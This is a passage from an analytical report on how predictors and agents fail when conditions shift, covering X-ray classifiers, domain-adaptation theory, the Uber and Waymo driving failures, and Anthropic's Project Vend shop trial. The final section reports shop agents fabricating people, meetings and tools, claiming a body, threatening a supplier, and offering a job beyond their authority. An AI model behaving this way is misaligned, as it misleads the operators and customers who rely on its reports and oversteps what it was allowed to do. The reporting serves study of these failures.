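| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, where that information was useless, all four unbalanced networks scored lower than the balanced one. The network that scored best at the training hospitals was the worst one to use elsewhere, so results from those hospitals alone would have led to the wrong choice.

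The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at just one hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained. Using the hospital as evidence can be reasonable, since a doctor at a hospital full of very sick patients should suspect pneumonia more readily than a doctor at a quiet clinic. But a network can go wrong when it applies the pneumonia rate from its training data to a hospital where that rate no longer holds.

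Some shortcuts would still give high scores at a new hospital but be useless for diagnosis. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube to treat it. A network could learn to detect the tube, score well at every hospital that treats patients the same way, and miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

Newer models still rely on shortcuts. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) names them as a reason why chest X-ray systems perform worse at new hospitals. *RoentMod* (2025) proposes a remedy, a program that adds one disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic, according to the later published version of *RoentMod*. Tests with these images showed that models built to detect many diseases were treating one disease as evidence of another, and training on the images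 removed most of this. But each edited image gained only one disease, so the retrained model tended to miss a disease when another was present. On X-rays from other hospitals, models trained on much larger collections still did better.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a different kind of failure. They trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, and in Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The rise probably reflects better labels, since five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi diagnoses, while software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports.

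The thresholds transferred much worse. At NIH, this network flagged 42.4% of patients with fluid in the lungs. At Stanford, with the same threshold, it flagged 0.8%, or one patient out of 121, because nearly all their scores had fallen below the threshold. The network still ranked patients with the condition above the others most of the time, so the problem would not be visible from the AUC alone. A hospital could correct the threshold if it had local cases with known diagnoses.

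### Changed inputs and changed meanings

In the usual notation, *x* is a predictor's input, such as an X-ray, and *y* is the right answer, such as "pneumonia". A change in the inputs alters P(*x*), the mix of cases, but leaves P(*y* | *x*), the probability of an answer given a certain input, the same. A change in meaning alters P(*y* | *x*).

Suppose a hospital uses its portable scanner only for patients who are too ill to walk to the X-ray department. If more such patients arrive, the predictor receives more portable X-rays, but each one is still as strong a sign of serious illness as before. If the hospital then buys ten more portable scanners and uses them for everybody, the word "portable" in the corner of the picture is no longer much of a sign that the patient is seriously ill.

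Anyone can detect a change in inputs by comparing old X-rays with new ones. When the meaning of the inputs changes, they may still look the same, as happened with the refund shop's parcel lockers, so somebody has to check the answers to find the change. Both kinds of change occurred with Epic's model in Michigan, where the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

### A limit on how bad it can get

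Shai Ben-David and colleagues gave the best-known mathematical account of such moves in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It covers yes-or-no predictions and measures error as the share of wrong answers. Apart from a correction for limited sample sizes, their bound is:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + *D* + *λ*

*D* measures how much the inputs at the two hospitals differ, using the rules the program could learn. Two such rules may disagree with each other more often at one hospital than at the other, and *D* is the largest difference in their disagreement rates over all pairs of rules. Engineers can estimate *D* without any diagnoses from the new hospital. *λ* is the smallest sum of errors at the two hospitals that any single rule can achieve.

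Suppose a predictor errs on 10% of cases at its original hospital, *D* is 0.15, and the best shared rule errs on 3% of cases at one hospital and 5% at the other. The predictor's error at the new hospital is then at most 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.33, or 33%.

This is an upper bound on the error, so the predictor might do just as well as before. For a large neural network, the bound can be too high to be useful. The network that recognised NIH X-rays and a rule that always answers "not NIH" disagree on 99.95% of NIH X-rays and on almost none from Mount Sinai. If the program could have learned either rule, *D* is close to 1, and the bound shows only that the error won't exceed 100%.

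The worst gap is in *λ*, because nobody can calculate it without correct answers from the new hospital. If two hospitals have identical patients but their doctors disagree about whether 5% of them have sepsis, *D* is zero because the inputs match. But any rule will be wrong about each of those patients at one of the hospitals, so *λ* is at least 0.05, and comparing patient records would not reveal this.

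### Equal scores, different behaviour

Engineers have to choose a model before they can move it to a new hospital. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that ordinary tests often can't settle this choice. A training task is underspecified if many different models do equally well on it. They used an epidemic as an example. Early case counts show how fast infections are growing, but a highly contagious disease with a short infectious period can produce the same early curve as a less contagious one with a longer period. The two epidemics can still have very different peaks.

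They then trained the same image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random starting values for part of the training. The copies scored almost the same on ordinary test images. But copies of the classifier for diabetic eye disease differed much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and copies of the classifier for skin conditions varied in accuracy on some skin types.

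As in the refund shop example, two rules fit the same record, but here the wrong rule can be selected by chance rather than by a person. The experiments rest on the assumption that the copies are equal on the ordinary test, and they don't establish how large the differences will be in another system. D'Amour and colleagues recommended extra tests for the properties that matter in use, but these can reveal a problem with a new camera only if somebody thinks to test one.

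### What an agent must know to cope with change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that copes well with many shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings, meaning a description of what causes what. An observer who saw how the agent adjusted to enough different shifts could reconstruct that model from its choices. The closer those choices are to the best possible ones, the more accurate the reconstruction.

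In the X-ray case, a causal model would record that pneumonia clouds the lungs, that the hospital determines which metal token appears, and that the token has no effect on the lungs. An agent with that knowledge could disregard the token in Indiana, but an agent that knew only which features tend to occur together would have no reason to do so.

The theorem assumes that the agent can adjust to each shift, in effect because it has information about what has changed. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects the outcome but not the other facts the outcome depends on, and that no single choice is best everywhere. The theorem covers only changes to variables already in the model, so it does not cover a product recall at a shop that has never had one, which would add a new variable.

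The theorem is relevant to the first premise of the contextual-judgement argument, because an agent with a good causal model could handle combinations of causes it had never encountered. But the theorem doesn't show how to build such an agent, and X-rays from two hospitals would be poor data to start with.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that, even when an agent has a causal model, an observer sometimes cannot tell from its past behaviour what it will do after a shift. The paper defines a shift in a variable as a change in the mechanism that produces it, in the hidden factors that affect it, or in both.

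Bellot and colleagues describe a medical agent that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training data, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. Blood pressure has two possible levels, and 40% of patients are naturally at the first. Then another drug puts every patient at that level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the training data exactly. In one, A will now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the other, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. The training data can't be used to tell which model is right, because they don't record how patients respond when a drug sets their blood pressure. An observer who doesn't know which model the agent has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose.

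If the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. Experience in several environments narrows the range of possible choices, and data on the patients at the new hospital can too. The proofs assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training and picks the decision that is best according to its model, and that the observer sees only the agent's behaviour.

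This is a limit on the observer, and the agent may still choose well. The proof would also apply to a human agent, such as a doctor whom someone knew only from her past prescriptions, though in practice her colleagues know much more about her.

### Noticing that a case is strange

A predictor that could detect cases outside its domain would be far safer, even if it could only respond by calling a doctor. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Zhen Fang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a program can learn to do this when all its training examples come from inside its domain. The program must classify familiar cases and reject unfamiliar ones. With enough examples, it must come close to the best result that its type of rule allows, whatever unfamiliar cases turn up.

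Fang and colleagues proved that no learning method can guarantee detection of unfamiliar cases if those cases can be of any kind. Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases can also make a guarantee impossible. For example, a set of blood results from Michigan may be identical to one in Epic's training data, and a detector then can't tell them apart from the numbers. A guarantee is possible under stricter conditions, for instance if the number of possible inputs is finite, the two groups never overlap, and the program can learn a rich enough set of rules. Even without a guarantee, a detector may catch most of the unfamiliar cases that a particular hospital actually gets.

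Zech's network for identifying hospitals was trained on X-rays from every hospital it had to recognise, so it didn't solve the problem. Knowing that an X-ray comes from Stanford also doesn't show whether the diagnosis is wrong.

Hospitals often hope that heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of an X-ray that influenced the network, will help doctors catch such errors. Chapagai and colleagues found that on Stanford X-rays, the hottest point of one network's map fell inside the diseased area in 57.5% of cases, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked. They also measured how much each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never raised the AUC for spotting errors by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it lowered the AUC for one network, because the warning signal did not transfer between hospitals. More concentrated maps were slightly more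 likely to accompany errors at NIH, whereas in Hanoi they were less likely to.

Filtering by confidence alone worked better, but many false alarms remained. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half in which it was most confident reduced this to 42.1%. Language models can also estimate how likely they are to succeed, which raises the same question of whether the estimates remain accurate in unfamiliar cases.

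Neither the Michigan study nor the X-ray study tested doctors at an unfamiliar hospital, so they can't show that people adapt to new hospitals better than models do. Doctors miss sepsis too. When Epic's second version was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected anything, depending on the health system. Psychologists have also found that simple formulas often match or beat clinicians at prediction. Staff in Michigan who received the original model's alerts could see that most were false, but they couldn't see the cases it missed in the same way, because a missed case produces no alert. Finding those cases required a count across 38,455 hospital stays.

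## Driverless cars and the events their makers did not plan for

Unlike the X-ray networks, driverless cars have a written operational design domain, which is the industry's main remedy for brittleness. The maker decides which roads, speeds and weather the car can handle, keeps the car within those limits, and gives it a fallback.

The fallback depends on whether anyone is at the wheel. A test car usually has an employee in the driver's seat who is supposed to take over. A driverless taxi has no driver, so it must stop somewhere safe by itself or send a question to staff in an office, which the industry calls remote assistance. Stopping is a worse fallback for a car than for the refund agent, because a refund can wait until Monday but a car that stops in a junction blocks traffic.

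This remedy assumes that a car can detect when it is leaving its domain. Detecting a mapped boundary or a speed limit is easy, but recognising an unfamiliar scene is much harder, as it was with unfamiliar X-rays. The remedy also assumes that the car can cope with whatever happens inside the domain. Makers can easily list the speeds and types of road they approve, but not all the events that can happen on those roads. Nearly all the failures below happened on roads and in weather that the makers had approved.

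### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with driving software made by Uber's self-driving unit, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) lists Uber's limits for testing in Tempe. The car could drive at up to 45 mph on urban and rural roads, by day or night, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. The software would start only on a mapped route, but an Uber employee had to judge the weather. On the night of the crash, the car was within all these limits. It was on its usual 11.2-mile loop, on a dry road with street lights, at no more than 45 mph.

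The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then picked her up too. The software classified her as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
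| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. Earlier positions matter because a single position doesn't show direction. Two sightings half a second apart, the second a little closer to the car's lane, can suggest that somebody is crossing. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. Herzberg was crossing the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as an object that had just appeared.

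The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It had no goal, such as crossing the road, for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the investigators as saying, "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." That is slightly too strong, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. However, it never classified Herzberg as one.

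The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also designed it to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the employee took over, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the employee during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that, the software was not set to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

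Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within those limits. When the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was still nearly 50 metres from her. If the software had predicted then that the bicycle was crossing, the car could have stopped without any emergency braking.

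A driver who can't tell whether the shape ahead is a car or a bicycle has a good reason to slow down. Uber's software changed its classification several times a second, which showed that it was uncertain, but its design did not treat that uncertainty as a reason to brake.

The employee was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing one. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. Uber's fallback relied on a person staying attentive while a machine did the work, and whether people can do that is a separate problem. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests and had cut the crew from two employees to one.

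The situation was not very strange either. Herzberg was crossing illegally, and signs on the central strip directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. But the strip also had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath leading to the road. The city replaced the brickwork with rocks after the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when that could only lessen the impact.

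### The power cut in San Francisco

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. When the software meets something it can't resolve, it sends a question and pictures from the cameras to remote staff. They answer or suggest a path, but the software still drives the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars blocked streets and the company paused its service, as Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. According to the company's own account a few days later, its software treats them as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived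 at once that a queue formed. Some cars waited in the road for a reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 staff can each answer one question a minute. On a normal day five questions arrive each minute, and nobody waits. If 300 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits ten minutes. Every car has asked for help, as graceful degradation requires, but together the waiting cars jam the city. This is another example of the saturation Woods describes. Since a single cause can make every car need help at once, a fallback that depends on people must have enough staff to handle them all.

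Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests for confirmation. No single car could get this information from its own cameras.

### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, which detected the hazard too late, Waymo's software detected the water in time to slow down, but it responded as a driver would to a large puddle.

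Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time. Recalling a driverless fleet rarely means taking the cars to a garage, because the company owns them and can change them remotely. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict the cars' operating domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This did not improve the software's handling of water, and Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy at the time of the filing.

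Waymo shrank the domain quickly, on the day of the incident, but this works only if somebody can predict where flooding will occur. According to Engadget, a Waymo car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, and the company had to pause its service there. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that flooding led to pauses in five southern cities in May.

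On 18 November 2026 heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. One Waymo car stopped in a flooded junction and blocked traffic, and another sat disabled in the water on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. The software needs a threshold for turning back, but the water's surface does not show its depth. The car will drive into a flood if the threshold is too high, or stop for puddles and block the road if it is too low.

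People also misjudge flooded roads. The US National Weather Service says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into the water. A driverless car entering a flooded road is therefore poor evidence that software lacks a judgement people have. A local driver may know that a certain underpass always floods, but Waymo can add that to its maps.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo had planned for this situation, but its cars began passing stopped buses in September 2025.

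Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was meant to stop for school buses that were letting children on or off, and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include buses. These two aims did not conflict in this way until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to make room.

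In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of understanding. The car detected the bus and stopped for it. Keeping clear of buses is normally a good rule, but it exists to help a bus that is trying to move. A bus with its stop arm out is not trying to move, so the reason for the rule does not apply. MYCIN's rule against tetracycline for children had the same weakness.

It also shows that improving one part of an agent can make another part brittle. Engineers changed how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, and this affected how the cars behaved around school buses. Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

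The remedy did not end the violations. Government Technology quotes a complaint that a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses were loading and unloading, according to The Robot Report. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under examination came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

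Most violations could fall after the update even if the rate per mile had dropped, because the original fault lasted about two months and a whole year of driving followed the update. The later violations may also have other causes. Even so, Waymo had months to deal with a known and common situation, and its cars still handled it incorrectly.

### Closed lanes and a rolling roadblock

Roadworks can make a road differ from the car's map. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, mentions a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month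 with the police behind it.

Waymo gives two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the one behind the school-bus violations, because in both cases the software put a usually sensible aim ahead of a more important one. The remedy improved the software's recognition of construction zones, changed its priorities, made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in roadworks, and gave remote staff more ability to help. Waymo's cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June.

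The problem recurred between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain to keep them away from closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to a Waymo filing to NHTSA described in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. None of the 11 incidents involved a crash or an injury.

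Californian police sometimes use a rolling roadblock to slow a whole freeway, usually so that somebody can clear debris or an accident further ahead. An officer zigzags a patrol car across the lanes with its lights on. When a Waymo car met one of these roadblocks, it tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

This is the clearest case in the set for the contextual-judgement argument. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls meeting such a roadblock soon after moving to California. He didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasoning that an officer swerving with flashing lights was not inviting him to race. He didn't need a rule for the manoeuvre because he could work out roughly what the officer wanted. His account is only one driver's memory and doesn't show how often newcomers get it wrong, but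 most would plausibly do the same.

In mid-November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. Waymo then took its cars off freeways across the country. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. It did not yet have a permanent fix to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

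Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall". That may work for situations common enough to learn from. But the trouble with closed lanes makes this approach look slower than he suggests, because Waymo had already recalled its cars over construction zones in June. A closure can consist of cones, signs, a patrol car or a lorry with an arrow on it, in any arrangement. As with McCarthy's rowing boat, nobody can list every combination.

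### An officer out of sight

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Crossing traffic then came between the car and the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without a signal from the officer to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

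The car lost track of the order because, Waymo found, its software did not adequately retain an officer's command while the officer was temporarily out of view. Unlike most of what a car's cameras detect, a signal to stop stays in force after it has disappeared. An officer may raise a hand for two seconds, but the driver must wait until the officer waves the traffic on. The software therefore has to store the command along with the event that will end it, and keep obeying the command if a passing lorry blocks the view.

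Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault. It dropped Herzberg's earlier positions when it reclassified her, much as Waymo's software lost an order when the officer went out of view. An engineer who knows about either fault can fix it by making the software keep the missing information. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The company knows of no other collision with this cause.

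A learner on a first driving lesson would probably have stayed put. People learn as small children that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it steps out of sight. Because nobody needs to teach them this later, an engineer can easily forget to write it down.

### Safer on average

These incidents are only part of Waymo's record. By September 2026 the company claimed that its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that the cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, or about 92% fewer.

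A 2025 study in Traffic Injury Prevention by Kusano and colleagues, who are researchers at Waymo, shows most clearly how such figures are produced. They counted the crashes Waymo's cars had over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They estimated the human crash rate from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same cities, adjusting for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer that seriously injured or killed anyone.

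Waymo has an interest in the result, but American companies must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, so outsiders can check the counts. The human benchmark is more open to argument. It includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. It also covers ordinary streets but not freeways, where the closed-lane incidents happened. Still, the reduction is too large to dismiss, and most of it probably comes from ordinary driving, where the software can't be distracted by a phone.

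A fleet can have a record like this and still do worse than a novice in rare situations. Suppose that 0.1% of all miles involve something strange, such as a police roadblock. Human drivers have one injury crash per million ordinary miles and five per million strange ones. The fleet has 0.2 per million ordinary miles but 50 per million strange ones, ten times the human rate. All these figures are invented. Over 100 million miles they give:

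- human drivers: 99.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 100.4 crashes
- the fleet: 99.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 50 = about 25 crashes

The fleet has 75% fewer crashes overall, although it is far more dangerous when something strange happens. Strange miles are so rare that they hardly affect the total. At these crash rates, the fleet would lose its advantage only if more than about 1.7% of miles were strange. That could happen during a flood or a power cut, or if the company moved its cars to a city with many roadworks.

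Waymo's cars run much the same software, so an unusual situation that one car handles badly will often cause others to fail too, whereas human drivers make mistakes for many different reasons. In a single day, seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. But one good update to that software reaches thousands of cars within days, while every new human driver has to learn from scratch.

Crash counts are a poor measure of rare dangers until the cars have encountered them many times. None of the 11 cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn crashed, but if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a crash, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The absence of crashes therefore doesn't rule out a serious risk to the people working in those lanes.

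The overall injury rate is the right measure for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on its streets, provided the cars will drive on the same kinds of street as in the data. Waymo's cars do very well on this measure, according to the published figures. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human-driven taxi for an ordinary trip across town can use the same figures.

California's freeway ban called for a different comparison. The state had to consider road crews, who meet these cars only at closures, so an average over millions of uneventful miles does not measure their risk. It would be more useful to compare the share of closed lanes that Waymo's cars enter with the share that human drivers enter on the same roads. The human share would not be zero, since drivers do crash into roadworks and hundreds of people die in American work zones every year.

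## A language model put in charge of a small shop

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave a language-model agent a broad goal, some tools and very few rules, and let it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Waymo's software, by contrast, works within a written domain and follows many specific rules of the road. The shop agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic ran the experiment with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents.

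### One fridge and a broad goal

The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet where customers paid. Anthropic's report on the trial, *Project Vend*, includes part of the agent's instructions, which describe the agent as the owner of a vending machine. It had to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the amount of money it started with.

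The agent, which Anthropic nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and answered questions for free. They also acted as the wholesalers, without telling the agent.

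Claudius handled some requests nobody had planned for well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and the agent began selling "specialty metal items". It also refused orders for harmful substances. But the shop lost money, mostly through errors in ordinary shopkeeping.

### Cubes, discounts and a blue blazer

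Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. A shopkeeper would check the cost before naming a price. Claudius could have looked it up, but the cost was not in the information it had when it wrote a quote.

Claudius also missed an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. A web search would have shown that the six-pack costs $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

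Claudius gave discount codes to people who asked for them and gave some goods away. One employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up 99% of its customers. If they all claimed it, this would be almost the same as cutting every price by a quarter. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It had the relevant fact and drew the right conclusion but did not stick to it, whereas a human shopkeeper would probably have remembered the decision the following week.

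Anthropic lists memory among the agent's main difficulties, and suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the discounts resemble Waymo's school-bus violations, because in both cases a normally sensible aim overrode a more important one.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

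Unlike a human shopkeeper, Claudius had to work out whether it had a body. Its instructions described it as a digital agent, so it had the information it needed. But parts of the set-up were misleading. For example, the instructions described its Slack messages as email. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode, and a single case can't show how common such confusion is. The way it ended is not reassuring either, because Claudius returned to normal through another false belief. After noting that it was April Fool's Day, it recorded a meeting with security that never took place and said that somebody had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human.

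### A Cybertruck for one dollar

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. The machines had used six language models, served more than 500 people and sold over $14,000 of goods. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) concludes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from staff.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" with everything at $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer ordered $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and the agent let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying.

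Then someone asked whether the happy hour made financial sense. The agent calculated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It eventually cancelled the orders. Evidently it could tell a ruinous sale from a sensible one, but it did not compare cost with revenue until someone prompted it. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often got them to pursue it again. This complicates the first premise of the contextual-judgement argument, because an agent may be able to draw a distinction and still fail to use it when it matters.

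In another case, the agent did lack information. Slack showed it only its customers' names, so somebody was able to pose as an Andon Labs employee by copying their profile, and persuaded the agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A shopkeeper who knew the employee would have spotted the impostor in person, though someone who saw only the name might also have been fooled. The price should still have raised suspicion. No order went through, because a person had to approve every purchase.

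Models from other companies also made things up to satisfy customers. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 claimed to have a nonexistent tool for filling an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs founder questioned it, the agent described the tool's inputs in detail.

### The second phase

Anthropic continued the trial with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and gave the agent better tools and stricter procedures. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes this phase. Weekly losses became rare and the shop expanded to New York and London, but it still could not reliably make a profit even on its most popular products.

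| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer Claude models | No separate measurement |
| Stock records that always show what the shop paid | Less risk of selling at a loss, but no separate measurement |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
| A second agent as chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as much store credit |
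| A separate agent for custom merchandise | A decent profit on many of its products |
| Firmer instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |

Anthropic considers the required check one of the most effective changes. The staff had in effect rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, since a checklist helps a shop avoid repeating past errors. The chief executive, an agent named Seymour Cash, was less useful. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents messaged each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both used the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct.

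Claudius also remained easy to mislead. Staff were choosing a name for the new chief executive, and one of them claimed that his whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted this without evidence, where a human shopkeeper would have asked to see the votes. After more persuasion, it announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the actual chief executive.

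When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves, whom nobody had identified. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone. The pay it offered was $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A local shopkeeper would have known about the minimum wage, and Claudius could have looked it up.

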